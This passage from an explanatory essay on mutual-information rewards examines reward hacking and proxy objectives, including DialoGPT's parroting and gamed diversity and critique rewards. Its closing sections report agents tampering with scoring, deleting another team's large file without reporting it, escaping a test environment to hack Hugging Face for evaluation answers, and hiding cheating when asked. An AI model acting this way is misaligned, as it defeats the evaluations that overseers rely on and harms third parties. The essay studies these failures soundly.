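Adding mutual information to the correctness reward helped Qwen on both measures. Llama gained 0.8 points with five attempts but lost 6.2 with one, and R1 fell below its starting level. With 500 problems, the difference between two five-attempt scores for Qwen or Llama has a standard error of roughly 1.5 to 2 points, so Qwen's gain of 3.2 points over correctness training is suggestive, and Llama's 0.8 could easily be chance. The results are also somewhat biased towards the method, because Shah and colleagues left out runs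 that had clearly collapsed and chose the best of the remaining settings.

Training on mutual information alone raised Qwen's five-attempt score by 5.2 points and Llama's by 0.8, without using any correct answers. These runs often collapsed, so the figures come from the last version saved before the collapse, at step 800 for Qwen and step 200 for Llama. Qwen's single-attempt score also rose by 8.2 points, which is surprising for a reward that does not depend on correctness. Part of this rise could come from formatting, because the grading program took the last word containing a digit when it found no marked answer. A model could therefore improve its score by ending its solutions differently.

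With few constraints, the mutual-information reward can make models collapse into gibberish. Shah and colleagues found that models often learned to write a different kind of gibberish under each number, even when training also rewarded correctness. In one Llama run, training accuracy ended at 1.0 per cent while the mutual-information reward was 6.35. A KL penalty prevented R1 from collapsing, probably because gibberish is very unlikely under the original model.

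In a smaller experiment, the model received three digits and had to write an expression with two of them that equalled the third. The expression had to be exactly three tokens long (a digit, an operator and a digit), which left no room for a marker, so the model could make its output depend on the strategy number only by choosing a different expression. Different strategies came to favour different operators, and the share of problems solved within five attempts rose from 79.3 to 89.7 per cent. The single-attempt rate fell from 79.3 to 39.0 per cent because some strategies relied on operators that seldom worked.

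In the mathematics problems, a model can change its language or layout without changing its answer. Shah and colleagues suggest that this is why Qwen's single-attempt accuracy did not fall. But a model can also earn the reward through these changes alone, without finding a new way to solve the problem.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a pretrained model label its own training data. A typical item contained a question and a proposed answer, and the label was True or False. The method looks for labels that are mutually predictable, meaning that the model can infer each one from all the others. It adds up

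log p(yᵢ|xᵢ, all the other labelled items)

over the items. The labels should score well if they all reflect one concept that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

Labels also score well on predictability if they are all the same. After a long list of items marked True, a language model will predict True for the next one with near certainty. Mutual information would not reward this, because identical labels have zero entropy and so carry no information about one another. The failure is more like answering "I don't know" than like parroting, since plain likelihood also favours a single safe output.

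Wen and colleagues ruled out many such solutions with a second term. Their full score is

U = αP − C

where P is the total mutual predictability, C counts pairs of labels that contradict each other, and α is a weight. Two different answers to the same mathematics problem cannot both be true. When the model compares two responses, A and B, it cannot judge both that A is better than B and that B is better than A.

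The penalty for contradictions is small. Wen and colleagues usually started with α at 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, so a gain of 0.04 in total log-probability offsets one contradiction. They found that maximising U still left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. Whenever a new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every consistent combination of labels for the two items and keeps the one with the highest score.

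The rules allow at least one uniform labelling. A rule that two different answers cannot both be true still lets both be false, so a set labelled entirely False contains no contradiction. For comparisons, an example in the appendix requires two opposite claims to have opposite labels, which excludes labelling everything True or everything False.

Wen and colleagues tested the method without the consistency term. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the labels rarely became uniform, and the results were only moderately worse. On Alpaca, where the model judged which of two responses was more helpful and harmless, the labels almost always became uniform. One likely reason is that truth is easier for the model to recognise than helpfulness. If accurate labels are already highly predictable, uniform labels have less of an advantage.

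With the consistency term, models trained on these labels reached 90.9 per cent accuracy on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.0 per cent for models trained on the correct labels. On Alpaca they reached 68.0 per cent, compared with 65.5 per cent for models trained on human labels. But labels can be consistent and predictable without reflecting the concept a developer has in mind. Wen and colleagues also built a set of paired poems and labelled the poem that mentioned the sun as the better one in each pair. This criterion was arbitrary, and the model's labels were no better than guesses.

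They suggest, but did not test, using the method with a written constitution, a set of principles for a model's behaviour. The model would label which of two responses follows a principle more closely, and those labels would train a reward model. Directly rewarding mutual information between a principle and a response would carry the same risk as strategy numbers, because a response could reveal its principle by quoting it, without following it.

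### When a copy can earn the reward

Copying is easiest when the text to be recovered is already in the prompt, such as a user's message, a mathematics problem or a strategy number. If the text is a correct answer hidden from the model, the model has to work it out before it can state it. If the model writes both texts, such as its reasoning and its answer, it can make them match. But when all the responses to a prompt agree, comparing each response with the others removes most of the benefit of matching.

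Copying also takes up more of the response when there is more text to recover. A user's message may take dozens of tokens to repeat, and DialoGPT's parroting model had no other reward for answering it. A strategy number takes only one token, so the model can include it and still solve the problem correctly. The model can then earn both the correctness and mutual-information rewards without producing the variety that the number was meant to encourage.

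A second reward or an outside check limits copying only as far as it covers the behaviour developers want. Yao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example that doesn't involve copying in *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation*. Language models playing text games tended to overrate checking their inventory, and one model trained on these self-assessments spent 24 per cent of its moves checking it. For Llama 3 8B, adding a reward for self-assessments that agreed with the game's score raised the success rate in a cooking game from 28.5 to 34.7 per cent. In UpSkill, the correctness reward checks each answer, but no reward checks whether the five solutions use different methods.

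## What the copying shortcut shows about proxy objectives

Nobody has a formula for a good reply, but a backward model can score how well a message can be predicted from the reply. Li and colleagues therefore used mutual information as a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the behaviour its developers want. Using this proxy to choose among candidate replies often improved the replies, but training a transformer on it produced a chatbot that repeated what its users said.

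### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Goodhart's law is the observation that optimising a proxy tends to have perverse results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, attribute it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. One of their examples is a report that universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. A low acceptance rate may be a fair sign of a university's quality until the university starts managing the rate itself.

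The dialogue case fits this pattern. When people talk, a reply that lets you identify the message usually answers it, partly because people seldom repeat a message word for word. A chatbot trained on the backward likelihood often copies the message, so being able to identify the message from a reply is no longer a reliable sign that the reply answers it.

Reward hacking is the corresponding failure in reinforcement learning, where optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues define formally when this can happen. Let π be a policy, meaning a system's rule for choosing its outputs, and let J(π) be the average reward it earns. Two reward functions are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

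J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A pair of rewards is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. Here, J₁ is mutual information and J₂ is what users learn. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,024 characters, the truthful chatbot that said "I don't know" to a tenth of questions scored 0.9 bits on J₁, and the echo scored 1 bit. Only the truthful one told anyone a name or a telephone number, so switching to the echo raises J₁ and lowers J₂, which makes the pair hackable.

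This is a weak criticism, however, because almost every proxy is hackable in this sense. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a system may use any policy, including random ones, two rewards avoid the problem only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally. The main idea is to mix policies. Suppose two rewards never conflict, and take the policy that is best under both and the one that is worst under both. By choosing randomly between these two with suitable odds, a system can get any average reward in between. Any third policy therefore matches some mixture under the first reward and some mixture under the second. If those mixtures differ, one halfway between them beats the third policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, which contradicts the assumption that the rewards never conflict. For each policy, the two mixtures must therefore be the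 same, so the two rankings are identical.

The theorem covers rewards that stay fixed while the policy changes, such as the score from a fixed backward model. It does not apply directly to exact mutual information, which depends on the policy. In that case, the echo is already a counterexample.

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a narrower definition that compares the result of optimisation with a base policy, such as the system before training. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. It is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes the condition as

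J(π*) < J(π_base)

where π* is the best policy under the proxy and J is the true reward.

For DialoGPT, the base policy is the chatbot before training on the backward likelihood. The first condition probably holds, since judges preferred the replies that scored highest under the backward model to ordinary ones. The second almost certainly holds if copying is the best policy, though nobody asked judges to rate the parroting model. The proxy was still useful, despite being hackable, when the system could only choose from 16 samples, since judges rated the reranked system above the base policy.

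### Where the argument for the proxy fails

Spelled out, the case for rewarding mutual information has three steps:

1. Informative replies make the message easy to guess.
2. So replies that make the message easy to guess are informative.
3. So a system that maximises this ease will give informative replies.

The first step has exceptions, such as the shop's "Yes", which told customers what they wanted to know without revealing their question. The second step assumes the converse of the first, that a reply is informative if it identifies its message. Even if every informative reply did identify its message, uninformative replies could identify it too, and a copy of the message does so perfectly.

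Zhang and colleagues argued more carefully that the backward likelihood penalises bland replies because such replies could follow many different messages. If bland replies make the message hard to guess, it follows that a reply that makes it easy to guess is not bland. But such a reply can still be uninformative. A copy of the user's message fits almost no other conversation, so it isn't bland, but it tells the user nothing.

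The second step can still work as a rule of thumb. For example, a forward model might produce 1,000 replies, of which 100 are informative, 898 are bland and two are copies. If 80 of the informative replies, nine of the bland ones and both copies make the message easy to guess, then 80 of those 91 replies, or 88 per cent, are informative. A developer who inspected a sample of the 91 would find the proxy quite reliable.

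Maximising the score, however, picks the top member of this group rather than a typical one, and the top member is a copy whenever a copy is available. If the system draws 16 replies at random from this distribution, the list contains an informative reply that identifies the message about 74 per cent of the time and a copy only 3 per cent of the time. If it draws 1,000, the list contains a copy 86 per cent of the time, even though the proxy is equally reliable on average in both cases.

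### Wrong objective, wrong estimate or limited search

When a chatbot copies or gives a bland reply, the output alone doesn't show what went wrong. The objective may rank the reply too highly even when every probability is exact. The objective may be sound but the learned model may estimate it badly. Or both may favour a better reply that the search never found. Different tests can separate these faults:

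| Fault | Test | Result that would indicate it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Score replies in a small artificial language where all the probabilities are known | A copy still beats a good answer |
| Wrong estimate | Compare the backward model's probabilities with how often each message really preceded the reply | The model overrates copies or underrates good answers |
| Limited search | Add a good answer to the candidates by hand | The answer scores highest, but the system had not produced it |

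The lists of stock replies in film dialogue came mainly from a fault in the search. In the invented question about the bar, the objective itself is wrong, because the near-copy outscores the answer at a λ of 1 even though all the probabilities are exact. PLATO-2's backward model may have estimated probabilities poorly if, as Bao and colleagues complained, it favoured shared words even though its training data contained no near-copies.

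Zhang and colleagues called DialoGPT's parroting a local optimum, which attributes the problem to the search. They could have tested this by scoring the human replies to the validation messages with the same backward model. If those replies had scored higher than the copies, the training had missed higher-reward replies. If they had scored lower, the search was finding high-reward replies, and the fault lay in either the objective or the estimate.

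The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault can aggravate another, as when a longer candidate list makes copies easier to find.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between two problems in training language models on human preferences. The first is that a reward model may learn to value features, such as length, that happen to accompany the answers people chose. The second is choosing how tightly to restrict the optimisation, since a tight restriction prevents improvement and a loose one lets the language model exploit the reward model's errors. The learned reward is meant to estimate human preference, so better estimation should bring it closer to the goal. A better estimate of mutual information, however, would still measure something other than the value of a reply.

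### Why distinct-n missed the copying

Researchers usually evaluated MMI systems with distinct-n, which measures how varied the output is without comparing it to the users' messages. A chatbot that repeats every message therefore gets the same score as the messages themselves.

Suppose four users ask "What is your name?", "How old are you?", "Where do you live?" and "When did you arrive?" Ignoring punctuation, three possible chatbots would score as follows:

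| Replies | Words | Different two-word sequences | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" to all four | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| "John", "Twenty-five", "In Leeds", "Last night" | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Each question repeated | 16 | 12 | 0.75 |

The echo's distinct-2 score is more than twice that of the correct answers. Distinct-2 rises when a model stops answering "I don't know", which was the fault researchers were looking for, but it rises further when the model copies its input, so copying looks like more improvement.

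Adding a second measure of diversity does not help if copying can raise that measure too. For DialoGPT, Zhang and colleagues also reported an entropy score for four-word sequences. Reranking raised it from 9.12 to 11.25, above the 10.99 for human replies. That result does not show that the reranked replies were copies, but copying could have produced it. Comparing how much the reranked replies and human replies overlap with the message would have been a better check because it tests for copying directly.

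Distinct-n can also rise while quality falls for reasons unrelated to copying. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained language models with one reward for quality and another for giving varied answers to the same prompt. When they gave the diversity reward much more influence in one instruction-following experiment, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality score of a single answer fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

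### Irrelevant text and repeated critiques

Chen and colleagues also found a shortcut much like copying. Their diversity reward turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, then measures the volume spanned by the vectors for one prompt. Answers with more varied meanings span a larger volume. On school mathematics problems, they first combined this reward with a check of the final answer. The model learned to solve the problem and then add unrelated text. For instance, after correctly finding that Gretchen had 110 coins, it began a new question about the last digit of a sum of powers of five. The extra text made the answers look more varied without losing the correctness reward.

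The researchers tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the answer and the prompt, to reduce the reward for irrelevant text. The model then added text that was only superficially relevant. It answered a question about the time Bobby spent on lunches and breaks, then made up and solved another about walking Bobby's dog. Like mutual information in dialogue, the similarity term measured a connection to the prompt but not whether the added text was useful.

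The problem disappeared when Chen and colleagues replaced the check of the final answer with a reward model that scored the whole response. They consider the need for this change a limitation of their method, because checking the final answer is simpler and is common in training for reasoning.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two answers, write a critique of each and choose the better one, and encountered two shortcuts in succession. A reward for the right choice alone was too easy to earn because there were only two options. Even in state-of-the-art models, 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with flawed critiques. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that matched those written by people.

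The researchers first measured recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to produce too many critiques, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark performance. They switched to F1, which also accounts for how many of the model's own points match, so unmatched points lowered the score. Late in longer runs, the model began to repeat identical critiques. The critique reward rose unreasonably, responses became very long, and the reward for choosing correctly fell. The researchers then told the language model that scored the critiques to check for repetition first.

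A test before training did not reveal the first shortcut. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 critiques by hand as sound or flawed and compared several scoring methods with these labels. Recall was at least as accurate as F1 with each of the three language models they tried as scorers, and in the best case it matched 46 of the 49 labels. But those critiques came from models that had not yet trained on recall, so few would have been padded to raise it. Testing MMI on ordinary conversation has the same weakness, because verbatim copies are rare there.

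### The weight, intent and human ratings

The copying shortcut is partly the result of a badly set λ, the weight of MMI against plain likelihood, and not only of MMI itself. In the example about the bar, a moderate λ favours the short answer, but only if people rarely echo such questions. Tuning λ also requires a second measure of which replies are good, such as BLEU or human judgement. If the best setting limits the influence of mutual information, then the second measure and the likelihood term are what prevent copying.

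Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that the weight on the diversity reward matters less when the other reward covers the whole response. When they used the reward model and raised the diversity weight from 0.5 to 5, accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 74.6 to 77.7 per cent with one attempt and from 89.2 to 93.3 per cent with ten. Training without the diversity reward gave 76.8 per cent with one attempt and 87.9 per cent with ten. However, at a weight of 2, weakening a separate term that keeps the diversity reward bounded lowered single-attempt accuracy from 76.7 to 63.5 per cent.

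The formal definitions of "hacking" do not require intent, so the word can apply to DialoGPT even though it was not trying to game anything. Skalse and colleagues define optimisation as any search process that tends to move towards policies with a higher proxy reward, which includes gradient descent. They also mention an example from simulated evolution, which has no intent either. It designed a circuit that was supposed to generate its own oscillating signal but instead picked up radio signals from nearby computers.

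*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) provides some evidence that a model can learn an exploit with or without describing it. In one of the paper's tasks, a model had to link words into common phrases and list any doubts about its own answer. The grader read those doubts and could mark the phrases wrong because of them, so the model could score higher by expressing none. The researchers optimised the score in two ways, by changing the model's weights with reinforcement learning and by having a second language model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions.

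Both methods led to hacking. The rewritten instructions usually described the exploit plainly, while models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. In most runs, Biddulph and Carroll had told the second model to look for exploits, though a smaller test without that instruction suggested the same. When they removed the passages about the exploit from the instructions, the proxy reward fell and the true reward rose. So hacking is easier to find and remove when the intention is stated, but reasoning that doesn't mention it is poor evidence that a model hasn't hacked.

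A stronger objection is that human ratings improved. They clearly did for DialoGPT, so reranking its replies was a successful use of the proxy. On relevance, the reranked system was 10 to 14 percentage points ahead of the model alone (95 per cent confidence interval). Zhou and colleagues' raters saw little benefit from MMI, but that doesn't cancel the DialoGPT result, which came from a much stronger model and a larger set of messages.

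The ratings do not show that more optimisation would have brought further gains. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, then the true reward collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Miao and colleagues describe the same early improvement and later decline in training on human preferences. DialoGPT may have followed this pattern, with reranking in the stage where both rose and parroting in the stage after the true reward collapsed. But nobody collected ratings at stages in between, and the two systems differed in more than the strength of optimisation.

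### Do more capable models exploit proxies more?

Zhang and colleagues reported that recurrent networks trained in a similar way did not parrot. The transformer's architecture might explain the difference, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Even if architecture was the cause, the objective could still be flawed, because a flaw in an objective can go unnoticed until a system is able to exploit it.

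Research on other reinforcement learning systems supports this possibility. Skalse and colleagues report that better optimisation often changes behaviour in unexpected ways. In one case, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel, which beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. They also describe how Pan and others (2022) built flawed rewards for several tasks and found reward hacking in five of nine settings. Some of the changes were sudden, so good behaviour in a weaker system did little to guarantee good behaviour in a stronger one. The other four settings produced no hacking, so better optimisation does not always find an exploit.

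Results from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the security company Gray Swan, suggest that capability alone does not determine how often models cheat, because the strongest current models did not cheat most. In December 2026, OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1 per cent. The figures for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen were 8.0 and 18.6 per cent. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8 per cent for Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash.

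The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without filing a report.

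These rates measure how often models cheat, which depends on their training as well as their abilities. A capable model may cheat rarely and still find exploits that a weaker one could not. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

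Cheating rates also vary greatly between tests. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges and audited 1,518 attempts individually. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of apparent successes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the challenges on average but solved only 26.1 per cent legitimately. The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and most of them did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

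Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They cut the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though some instructions increased it for four models. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Similarly, a chatbot barred from repeating three-word phrases can still reword the user's message.
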